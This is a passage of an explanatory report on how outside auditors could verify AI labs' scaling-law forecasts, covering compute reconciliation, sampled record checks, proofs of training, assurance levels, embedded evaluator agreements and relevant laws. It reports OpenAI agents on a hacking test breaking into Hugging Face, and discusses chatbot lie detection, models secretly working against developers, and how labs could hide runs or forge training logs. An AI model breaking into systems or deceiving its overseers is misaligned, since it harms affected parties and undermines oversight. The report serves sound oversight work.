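Securities regulation would at least give the SEC the kind of power over AI labs that the FDA has over drug companies, because a lab can't sell shares to the American public without an effective registration statement. The SEC's own mining rule, adopted in 2018, requires a qualified person but doesn't require that person to be independent. A similar rule for AI would cover only claims a lab makes to investors, and unless the rule made scaling predictions compulsory, a lab could avoid it by leaving them out of its filings.

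Canada's rule also exempts established producers from the independence requirement in many cases, on the grounds that investors can judge their record. The same exemption in AI would favour the labs with the largest revenues, whose predictions matter most.

Even a signed estimate by a qualified person can be badly wrong. In 2016, Rubicon Minerals, another Canadian company, cut the resource estimate for its Phoenix gold project by more than 80%, after it had built the mine. The earlier estimate had gone through the 43-101 process. The rule makes it much harder to fake a gold deposit and easier to see who vouched for an estimate, but the geology can still differ from what the samples suggested.

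## Auditing the research records inside a lab

Canada's mining rule requires an expert to visit the mine because nobody can tell from a published estimate whether the samples behind it are genuine. The equivalent for a scaling claim is to inspect the lab's lists of training runs, the logs and saved models from those runs, and its internal forecasts. An auditor with all of these records could check things that outsiders can't, including whether the lab left out runs that went badly.

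No standard procedure exists for auditing a lab's research records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes many of the parts needed, but for auditing claims about safety and security. The table divides the audit of one scaling claim into eight steps and marks which parts come from that paper. The rest is inferred from financial auditing and from the faults that outsiders have found in published curves.

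| Step | Published proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the exact claim | Audit reports state their scope and assumptions | The wording for a scaling claim |
| 2. List every run | Auditors see training-run records and compute logs | Starting from the job scheduler |
| 3. Reconcile the list with computing bills | Auditors compare declared with logged compute | Using bills from outside the lab |
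| 4. Sample runs and inspect them | Auditors sample logs at random | The sample size |
| 5. Recompute the loss | Auditors run private tests and repeat internal ones | Applying this to pretraining loss |
| 6. Refit the curve | None | The whole step, based on refits of published papers |
| 7. Compare the result with dated forecasts | None | The whole step |
| 8. State an opinion and its confidence | Auditors report a level of assurance | The wording for a scaling claim |

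### Fixing the claim

Suppose a lab announces that its scaling law predicted its new model's performance with an error of only about 1%. An auditor can't test that as it stands, so the lab and the auditor would first agree on a more exact version:

- Before training began on 1 March, the lab predicted that a run of 10^26 FLOP would end at a loss of 1.90 on its private test text.
- The run ended at 1.92.
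- The fit used every pilot run of the same recipe above 10^20 FLOP.
- The lab made no other forecast for this run.

An auditor could confirm the predicted and actual losses from a dated file and a saved model. The statements about "every pilot run" and "no other forecast" are much harder to check and take up most of the audit work, because the auditor has to show that no other runs or forecasts exist. A lab could decline to make these statements, but readers would then know that the audit hadn't ruled out selective publication.

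### Building the list of runs

A job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to researchers' jobs, normally records who submitted each job, when it started and stopped, and how many chips it used. These logs are a better starting point than a list of runs that staff write for the auditor, because the scheduler creates each entry before anyone knows how the run will turn out.

The auditor still has to work out which jobs belong to which runs. A large run that crashes and restarts may appear as dozens of jobs, and one job may contain several small runs. Code versions and the names of saved models can help match jobs to runs.

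Next comes reconciliation, the comparison of two independent records of the same thing. In an invented example, cloud companies billed a lab for 100 million chip-hours during the period the audit covers:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving users | 55 million |
| Training runs on the list | 38 million |
| Unexplained | 7 million |
| Total billed | 100 million |

A lab could hide a whole programme of failed pilots or a couple of large runs in a gap of 7%, which is 7 million chip-hours. If a pilot run takes 20,000 chip-hours, 350 pilots would fit in the unexplained time. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier cost estimates, each would use about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the compute of the largest pilots behind Meta's Llama 3 forecast. The 7 million hours are also about two and a half times what DeepSeek reported for V3's official training run.

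The unaccounted-for chip hours could also have an innocent explanation. Labs pay for reserved chips that sit idle, and they use others to test hardware, clean data, generate synthetic text and evaluate models. If this lab can document 3.5 million idle hours, 1.5 million for synthetic data and 1.2 million for hardware tests, 0.8 million hours remain unexplained, enough for 40 pilots.

Whether 40 pilots matter depends on the claim. A tolerance of 1% of the total, similar to what financial auditors often use, would let a million hours go unexplained, enough for 50 pilots. A better threshold would be based on the smallest set of missing runs that could noticeably change the fitted curve.

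The auditor also has to check whether the 55 million hours attributed to serving users were actually spent on that. If 2% of them went to training, they would be enough for another 55 pilots. Comparing the hours with the number of tokens customers received would give a rough check. Bills also leave out chips the lab owns and time on a partner's computers, so the auditor would need hardware inventories and the partners' records.

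In 2020, OpenAI and its co-authors recommended a useful trial of this kind of accounting, in which at least one lab would measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report what it learned. Brundage and colleagues add that a company that fails to account for its compute may not fully understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

### Sampling the runs

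The auditor can't examine every run closely, so the next step is to choose some at random. If a share s of the records contains alterations, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is:

(1 − s)^k

If 5% of the records have been altered, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 5% chance of missing every altered one. This figure assumes that a check always detects an alteration and that the sample is a small part of the whole.

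| Share of records altered | Chance that 60 checks miss them all | Checks needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |

Random sampling is good at finding widespread tampering but can easily miss one important falsified result. If a lab has altered one run out of 2,000, a random sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore inspect every run close in size to the model in the forecast and every run the lab excluded from its fit, and sample only the rest.

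An auditor can test whether the runs on a lab's list are real by choosing some of them and looking for their logs. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from the bills, choosing blocks of chip-hours and tracing them to runs on the list.

For each chosen run, the auditor would compare the settings, logs and saved model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists records that a developer can sign and tie to a specific model file. These records include the data and code versions, the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), the chip type, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training log. A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone edits the log.

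An auditor can also use simple arithmetic to detect a misleading record. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 420 billion tokens needs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 20,000 chip-hours in this example. If the scheduler recorded 60,000 chip-hours, the lab may have trained three versions and reported only the best one. Hardware problems may also explain the extra hours, so the auditor would need to ask the lab what happened.

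### Measuring the loss again

The auditor then runs the saved models on the lab's private test text to check the published figure, and on text the auditor chose to check whether the result depends on that particular test or on copies of it in the training data. The auditor's text should be newer than the training data, and the lab should hand over the models before seeing it.

Measuring a model's loss is cheap. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so measuring the loss of a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly 16 chip-hours, or about $32 at $2 per chip-hour. If the losses on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average loss would be about 0.0006. Losses on neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real error would be larger, but the auditor could easily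 afford to reduce it by using more text.

The auditor should check whether the models come out in the same order on the auditor's text as in the published results, and improve by similar proportions. The losses themselves won't match, because some text is harder to predict. A difference in the order or proportions would mean the lab's claim holds for a narrower range of text than readers might assume. It wouldn't prove misconduct, since the choice of text can reverse a comparison even when the lab is honest.

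Models with different tokenizers need a common unit, such as the bits per byte that Suleyman suggested:

bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

If the file in the earlier tokenizer example is 4,000 bytes long, GPT-4 scores 0.328 bits per byte on it and GPT-4o scores 0.293.

Comparisons in bits per byte can still be unfair. A model usually predicts better when it is given more of the preceding text, so the auditor has to give every model the same amount. The auditor also needs a rule for which saved version to test, such as the last one before post-training, so that the lab can't pick one that scored well by chance.

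### From the refit to an opinion

With the exact loss for every run, the auditor can refit the curve without estimating values from a chart. The most informative refit includes the runs that the lab excluded. If the forecast hardly changes, the exclusions didn't matter, whatever the lab's reasons for them.

To check the forecast's date, the auditor needs a copy that the researchers couldn't have changed later. Funding requests are a promising place to look. A team that wants hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run probably has to tell managers or the board what the money will buy, and people outside the team keep copies of the request. The same files would show how earlier forecasts turned out, including unpublished ones.

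The auditor should then state in the opinion what the audit established and what remains open. For the invented lab, the auditor might report that the forecast predates the run, both loss figures are correct, 60 random checks found no altered records, and the funding files contained no second forecast, but that 0.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained. Separate findings are more useful than a single percentage of confidence, because the sampling result can be strong while the list of runs is still incomplete.

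Financial auditors have standard ways to express doubt. For example, they can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts with a stated exception, or a disclaimer, which means they couldn't get enough evidence to form a view. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much a reader can rely on an audit. The auditor accepts much of what the company says at the lower levels, but assumes at the highest level that the company may be trying to deceive. The last column of the table, which applies the levels to scaling claims, is inference. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

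| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could establish about a scaling claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions and their output scores through an interface; some internal documents | The loss of the models provided |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, interviews with staff across the company | That sampled runs match their records |
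| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs and compute accounts, authority to examine anything | That no large run is missing from the list |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | That even fairly small runs are not missing |

Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-2 audit can't detect undisclosed training runs. It might still catch a lab that picked favourable results from the records it showed the auditor. An auditor therefore needs much less access to verify that a model reached a loss of 1.92 than to verify that the lab used every pilot run.

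The higher levels may not be available yet. In January 2026, the paper described METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. According to its estimates, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

An audit of one scaling claim would be narrower than the company-wide audits the levels describe. It wouldn't have to examine safeguards against misuse, for example, but it would have to count compute across the whole company, because a missing run could be on any of the lab's machines. Cost is a weak objection, since even a few million dollars is little compared with the roughly $160 million estimated earlier for a 10^26 FLOP run.

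The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Research claims, such as forecasts of pretraining loss, are ordinarily outside its scope because they aren't about any of these risks.

A scaling prediction could fall within the scope of a safety audit if a lab used it to support a safety commitment, as it would under the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes. A forecast made only to attract investors would not. The paper allows that someone might accept its approach but prefer a different scope, and it gives a training compute figure as an example of something an auditor might verify. Safety and scaling audits would use the same records of training runs and compute, so a lab that had prepared for a thorough safety audit would already have much of what a scaling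 audit needs.

### How much access auditors need

Labs and auditors often argue about how much of a model an auditor should see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether other resources could make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how many of the target model's internal layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

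They used three tasks. The error in the first row of the table below is the average distance between the estimated and true gap. The other rows show a detection score, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

| Task | Models under audit | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditing networks; more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
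| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | The score stayed near 0.5 with only the final answer and rose as the auditor saw more of the model |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first visible internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

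More queries could make up for only some of the missing access. In the lie-detection task, 3,000 transcripts with no internal layers gave an average score of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave 0.92. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and compute together, based on what the auditor is trying to find out.

Estimating a gap between groups is the task closest to measuring a loss, because both are averages of a model's outputs. Its results suggest that an auditor who wants to recompute a loss should ask for more test text before asking to see the model's internal layers. In the manipulation task, the final answers alone didn't show that the developer had swapped them, which is a reason for auditors to run the saved model themselves instead of accepting the lab's results.

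In the lie-detection task, detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged 0.67 on new kinds. An automated check that learned to recognise one kind of false training record might likewise miss another.

None of the tasks involved finding a missing training run. Goyal and colleagues say others could add logs and documentation to their method, but they didn't test this, so their results don't show how many records an auditor needs. Querying a finished model any number of times wouldn't reveal how many failed pilots came before it, so an auditor would need records to find out.

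### Proofs that a model came from a stated run

An auditor who inspects a log still has to decide whether the lab carried out the training recorded there. Repeating the whole run would be expensive, and it wouldn't give a conclusive answer, because two genuine runs with different random starting points produce different parameters.

Short stretches of training are easier to repeat. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe and adapt a method called proof-of-learning in *SciCheck*. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next few steps and checks that the result closely matches the following copy. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently. Since proof-of-learning was introduced, researchers have found ways to construct false logs that pass the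 check and take less computation than honest training.

*SciCheck* makes forgery harder by requiring the developer to commit to each batch of saved copies, by publishing a code computed from them, before a random draw chooses which stretches to repeat. If a share s of the stretches is fabricated, k checks catch at least one with a probability of 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect false runs using only statistics, such as how much each training step changed the model. This caught some kinds of tampering, but runs that replayed genuine statistics looked no more unusual than honest ones. Repeating stretches of the training accounted for most of the method's success. The full system wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

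They tested it on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has about 800,000 times as many as the biggest of these. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model for comparison. No auditor could afford that for a frontier model. Repeating stretches of training took under 1.5 seconds per submission, so that part is more likely to work at a larger scale.

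Another approach, proof of training data, relies on the fact that language models tend to fit text unusually well for a short time after seeing it. A verifier can check whether each saved copy of the model does especially well on the text that the developer claims to have just used. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a developer can add undeclared data without removing this pattern, so the method is poor at detecting additions.

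Their own system writes a signed record of every training step and repeats a random 1% of them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when there was enough to affect the model meaningfully. Small changes are harder to find. If repeating steps were the only defence, a developer who altered 300 steps would escape detection about 5% of the time, and one who altered a single step would escape 99% of the time.

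The record-keeping made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory in the main tests with two chips. If a 19% slowdown persisted at frontier scale, it would add about $30 million to a $160 million run. The practical version also works only if the developer can't tamper with the disguised program that signs the records, and a determined lab would have plenty of time to try because the program runs on its own machines.

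A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Proving every step of training this way is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step for a modest image-recognition network. At that speed, a run with 160,000 steps would take over four and a half years to prove, even if a larger model took no longer per step.

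Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove only the finished model's loss. The developer commits to the model's parameters, the auditor chooses the test text, and the developer proves the loss of that exact model on that text. The main proof operations they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times don't cover a complete proof.

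This kind of proof fits the step in which the auditor recomputes a loss, and the lab wouldn't have to hand over its model. But the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which labs often keep secret. The proof also uses a copy of the model with rounded parameters, so its loss may differ slightly from the published figure, which could matter when a lab reports three decimal places. The proof doesn't show how the lab trained the model.

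The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader design called ZkAudit. The developer makes cryptographic commitments to the training data and the finished model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later ask other questions about the data or the model and receive answers with proofs, without seeing either.

All these methods check only runs that a lab has declared. *SciCheck*, for example, deliberately lets researchers experiment freely before they submit a run for verification. A lab that made ten forecasts could use it to prove that the one successful forecast came from a real run, without telling readers about the nine that failed. Proofs of training can make the sampled records more trustworthy, but auditors still need reconciliation to find missing runs.

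### Incomplete logs

Old records are likely to have gaps because labs delete logs to save space, staff leave, and projects move between computer systems. OpenAI's published losses go back to GPT-3.5, and an auditor might find that the saved models have survived better than the records of the pilots that came before them.

Tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change to an entry, would help auditors check future runs. They can't show whether older records were changed before the lab adopted the logs, and they don't guarantee that the original entries were true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes such a log for training, acknowledges that checking the log doesn't independently verify that the developer carried out the training correctly.

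Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees who know about missing records, and rewards for those who come forward. This could work well for large runs, which dozens of people may know about, but it is less likely to uncover forgotten pilot runs. For pilot runs, the auditor could reasonably ask the lab to keep scheduler logs and computing bills for a fixed period, and could limit the audit opinion to the years those records cover.

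### More records than people can read

The academic project *Pre-training under infinite compute* released logs of about 2,000 runs, and a frontier lab probably has far more. At two hours per run, one person would need about two years to read the logs of 2,000 runs.

Software can check every record for missing files, impossible dates and compute totals that don't match the size of the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audits where possible, and suggest AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share directly. An AI system could also read researchers' notes and flag runs for closer review.

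The auditor would need to test that system, especially if the lab supplied it, for example by planting 60 false records among the real ones. A system that misses 5% of such errors would find all 60 only about 5% of the time, so finding them all would be good evidence that its miss rate is below 5%. The planted errors would have to resemble those a lab might make, since the lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. People should still read a random sample of the records that the system passed.

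### Leaks of trade secrets

A complete list of runs would be very valuable to a rival, and even a summary of computing use can reveal too much. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a summary could alert competitors to a new pretraining run long before the model's release, and that a visible shift of compute towards internal research could push them to speed up.

They suggest that public reports give relative figures instead of exact chip-hours and come out after a delay. Third parties who received more detail would sign confidentiality agreements.

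For the audit itself, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from company mergers. Auditors can work on the lab's premises or in a "clean room", an isolated environment from which they can't copy files. A "clean team" sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where having seen it could create a conflict of interest. Anyone who leaked the material would face contractual and professional penalties.

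The lab can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. The person who reconciles the bills needs to know the length and size of each job but not the training recipe, and the person who inspects recipes doesn't need to know the lab's total compute. Someone still has to combine the findings, but that person could work mostly from the others' conclusions.

Secure hardware could reduce the exposure further by letting auditors run tests without seeing the model, and without the lab seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The method would work better for re-measuring losses than for inspecting logs, because an auditor often has to read a researcher's notes to understand why a run stopped. The auditor would remember those notes, so labs that share an auditor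 would still have some reason to worry about exposure.

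## Who audits, and who decides what is published

A careful auditor can still leave readers misinformed if the lab controls what the audit covers or what the report may include. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and some of the terms are public. The evaluators' announced tasks concern safety and don't include scaling predictions, but an audit of those predictions would depend on the same kinds of terms.

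### Terms that decide how far to trust an audit

A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid auditors who are likely to be difficult, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Working for free doesn't fully remove the incentive to be lenient. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with them because it receives access to unreleased models and free computing power.

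The lab also decides what the auditor may see, and so whether the auditor can look for missing runs.

Redaction is harder to settle because labs have good reasons to keep a training recipe out of a public report. But the number of unlisted runs may be both confidential and the main finding of an audit of a scaling claim, so a lab that can remove anything confidential could remove that finding.

The report should also record what the lab refused to provide and where the lab and the auditor disagreed. Apollo Research's list of its past work, *Scheming research*, includes an entry for Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of the model. Readers learn more from that entry, which states that Apollo declined, than they would if the list left the model out.

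It also helps to announce an audit before it starts. Suppose ten labs commission audits, four of the audits find serious omissions, and those four labs block publication. Readers see six clean reports, and they know to ask about the other four only if all ten audits were announced.

### Short reviews under confidentiality agreements

Before 2026, outside reviewers of the big American labs usually tested a model for a limited time under a confidentiality agreement. In one such review, METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous uses. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and METR had to show OpenAI its post about the review before publishing it.

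Labs often summarised outsiders' findings themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported such findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, "where possible and relevant".

Evaluators are often short of time too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

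### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms:

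- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- They had seven questions to answer. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and its own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope.
- METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.
- The researchers could describe the scope and terms in general. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

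Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved in the break-in.

The extra visits improved the report. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a recurring term they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

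The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. Reading them all in the six days, at eight hours a day, would have left each researcher under seven minutes per transcript. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. A statement on the first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. An audit of a scaling claim could include a similar statement to tell readers whether the material they can't see is important to its conclusions.

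The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting future investigators, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. Still, an auditor who needs a lab's invitation for the next investigation may soften a report without the lab asking.

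### The negotiations over publication

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

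According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

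OpenAI describes more generous terms than those of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI to approve the report. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

A ban on publishing confidential information would cover almost everything of interest in a scaling audit, including the compute used and the number of failed runs. The lab and the auditor could avoid a later argument by agreeing in advance which figures the report will include, whatever their values. These might include the predicted and measured losses, the number of runs the lab excluded, and the share of computing time the lab couldn't explain.

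Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could exploit. But a misleading loss curve needs a correction, and if the lab were selling shares in the meantime, delaying publication would mainly help the lab.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

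Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. The companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the releases.

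Accenture therefore has money at stake in Anthropic's success beyond any fee for the evaluation. Readers should know how much business the companies do together, though their relationship doesn't mean Faculty will be lenient. Anthropic could also insist on approving the reports if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had already published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A survey of the agreements by thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes Apollo Research's terms.

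| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to |
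| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's terms with OpenAI are the most useful guide to what a scaling audit might face. OpenAI can turn down requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

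Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The lowest point on OpenAI's loss chart comes from an unreleased model, so an auditor under the same restriction couldn't publicly report a mistake in that point.

Apollo's agreement similarly lets it publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The restriction would matter in a scaling audit if an engineer mentioned an abandoned run that wasn't on the lab's list.

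Many researchers said the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

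Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI can approve individual members of some of the teams and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

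OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety employees added to the distrust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason involved improper sharing of information during outside work on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other staff wary of talking to assessors, and an auditor looking for missing training runs would need to talk to staff.

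None of the four assessments would test OpenAI's loss curve. METR's comes closest because it covers checkpoints and records from a very large run, but OpenAI has limited the first phase to that run, so METR can't look for missing runs.

### What the law requires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluation. NPR wrote in September that no such law existed, overlooking Illinois's SB 315. The table lists the main rules and proposals.

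| Rule | Status | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | It requires outside audits, but only of safety practice. |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It covers only safety practice and doesn't require an outside audit. |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | It would have private bodies certify safety practice. |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | It would create a state register of AI auditors, without requiring audits of scaling claims. |
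| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | It covers only safety practice. |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | It reaches some research records, including training compute, but not finances. |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | It appears to cover only safety practice. |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge from September 2026 | It covers only safety practice. |

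Either of the two California bills would have to be reintroduced if it hadn't passed by the end of the legislative session on 31 August 2026.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It could apply to a scaling prediction a lab used to argue that its next model would be safe, but probably not to one aimed at investors. The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. As Goyal and colleagues note, the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger it.

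The EU has the strongest powers to inspect research records. Developers have to document how they trained a model and how much compute they used. The European Commission can demand that documentation, test the model, appoint independent experts, and fine the developer. It can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act or investigate serious risks, so a misleading forecast alone wouldn't justify using them. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see what it finds.

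Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. They submit this capability forecast to a regulator before the result is known, but the code was written to manage risk and doesn't require them to publish how accurate their forecasts were.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill was a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden much state law. The debate over the draft has been about state powers and when the government could block a dangerous model, which suggests that neither bill would give outsiders access to a lab's loss data.

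The White House accord commits its signatories to using an independent auditor or evaluator. But the one-page document doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so OpenAI can cite its limited pilots as part of keeping the pledge.

A lawsuit might uncover more records than any of these rules, because a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents, while an embedded assessor can only ask for them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

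### Taking the choice of auditor away from the lab

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits, so labs would no longer choose their own auditors. The proposal is for safety evaluations, but the same body could assign auditors to scaling claims if Congress gave it that job.

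An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence that audits could work better when the audited company doesn't choose or pay the auditor. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and for other inspectors to re-measure a sample of the results. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

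The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be due to random assignment. It also relied on inspectors being able to repeat a measurement. An AI auditor could repeat a loss measurement easily, but a second search for missing runs would take much more work.

The industry fees in the American proposal are optional, which is a weakness if labs can also opt out of the audits, because the labs with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. If most of their competitors joined, though, investors might ask why those labs hadn't.

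More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Those conditions would help, but the lab could still choose its evaluators.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

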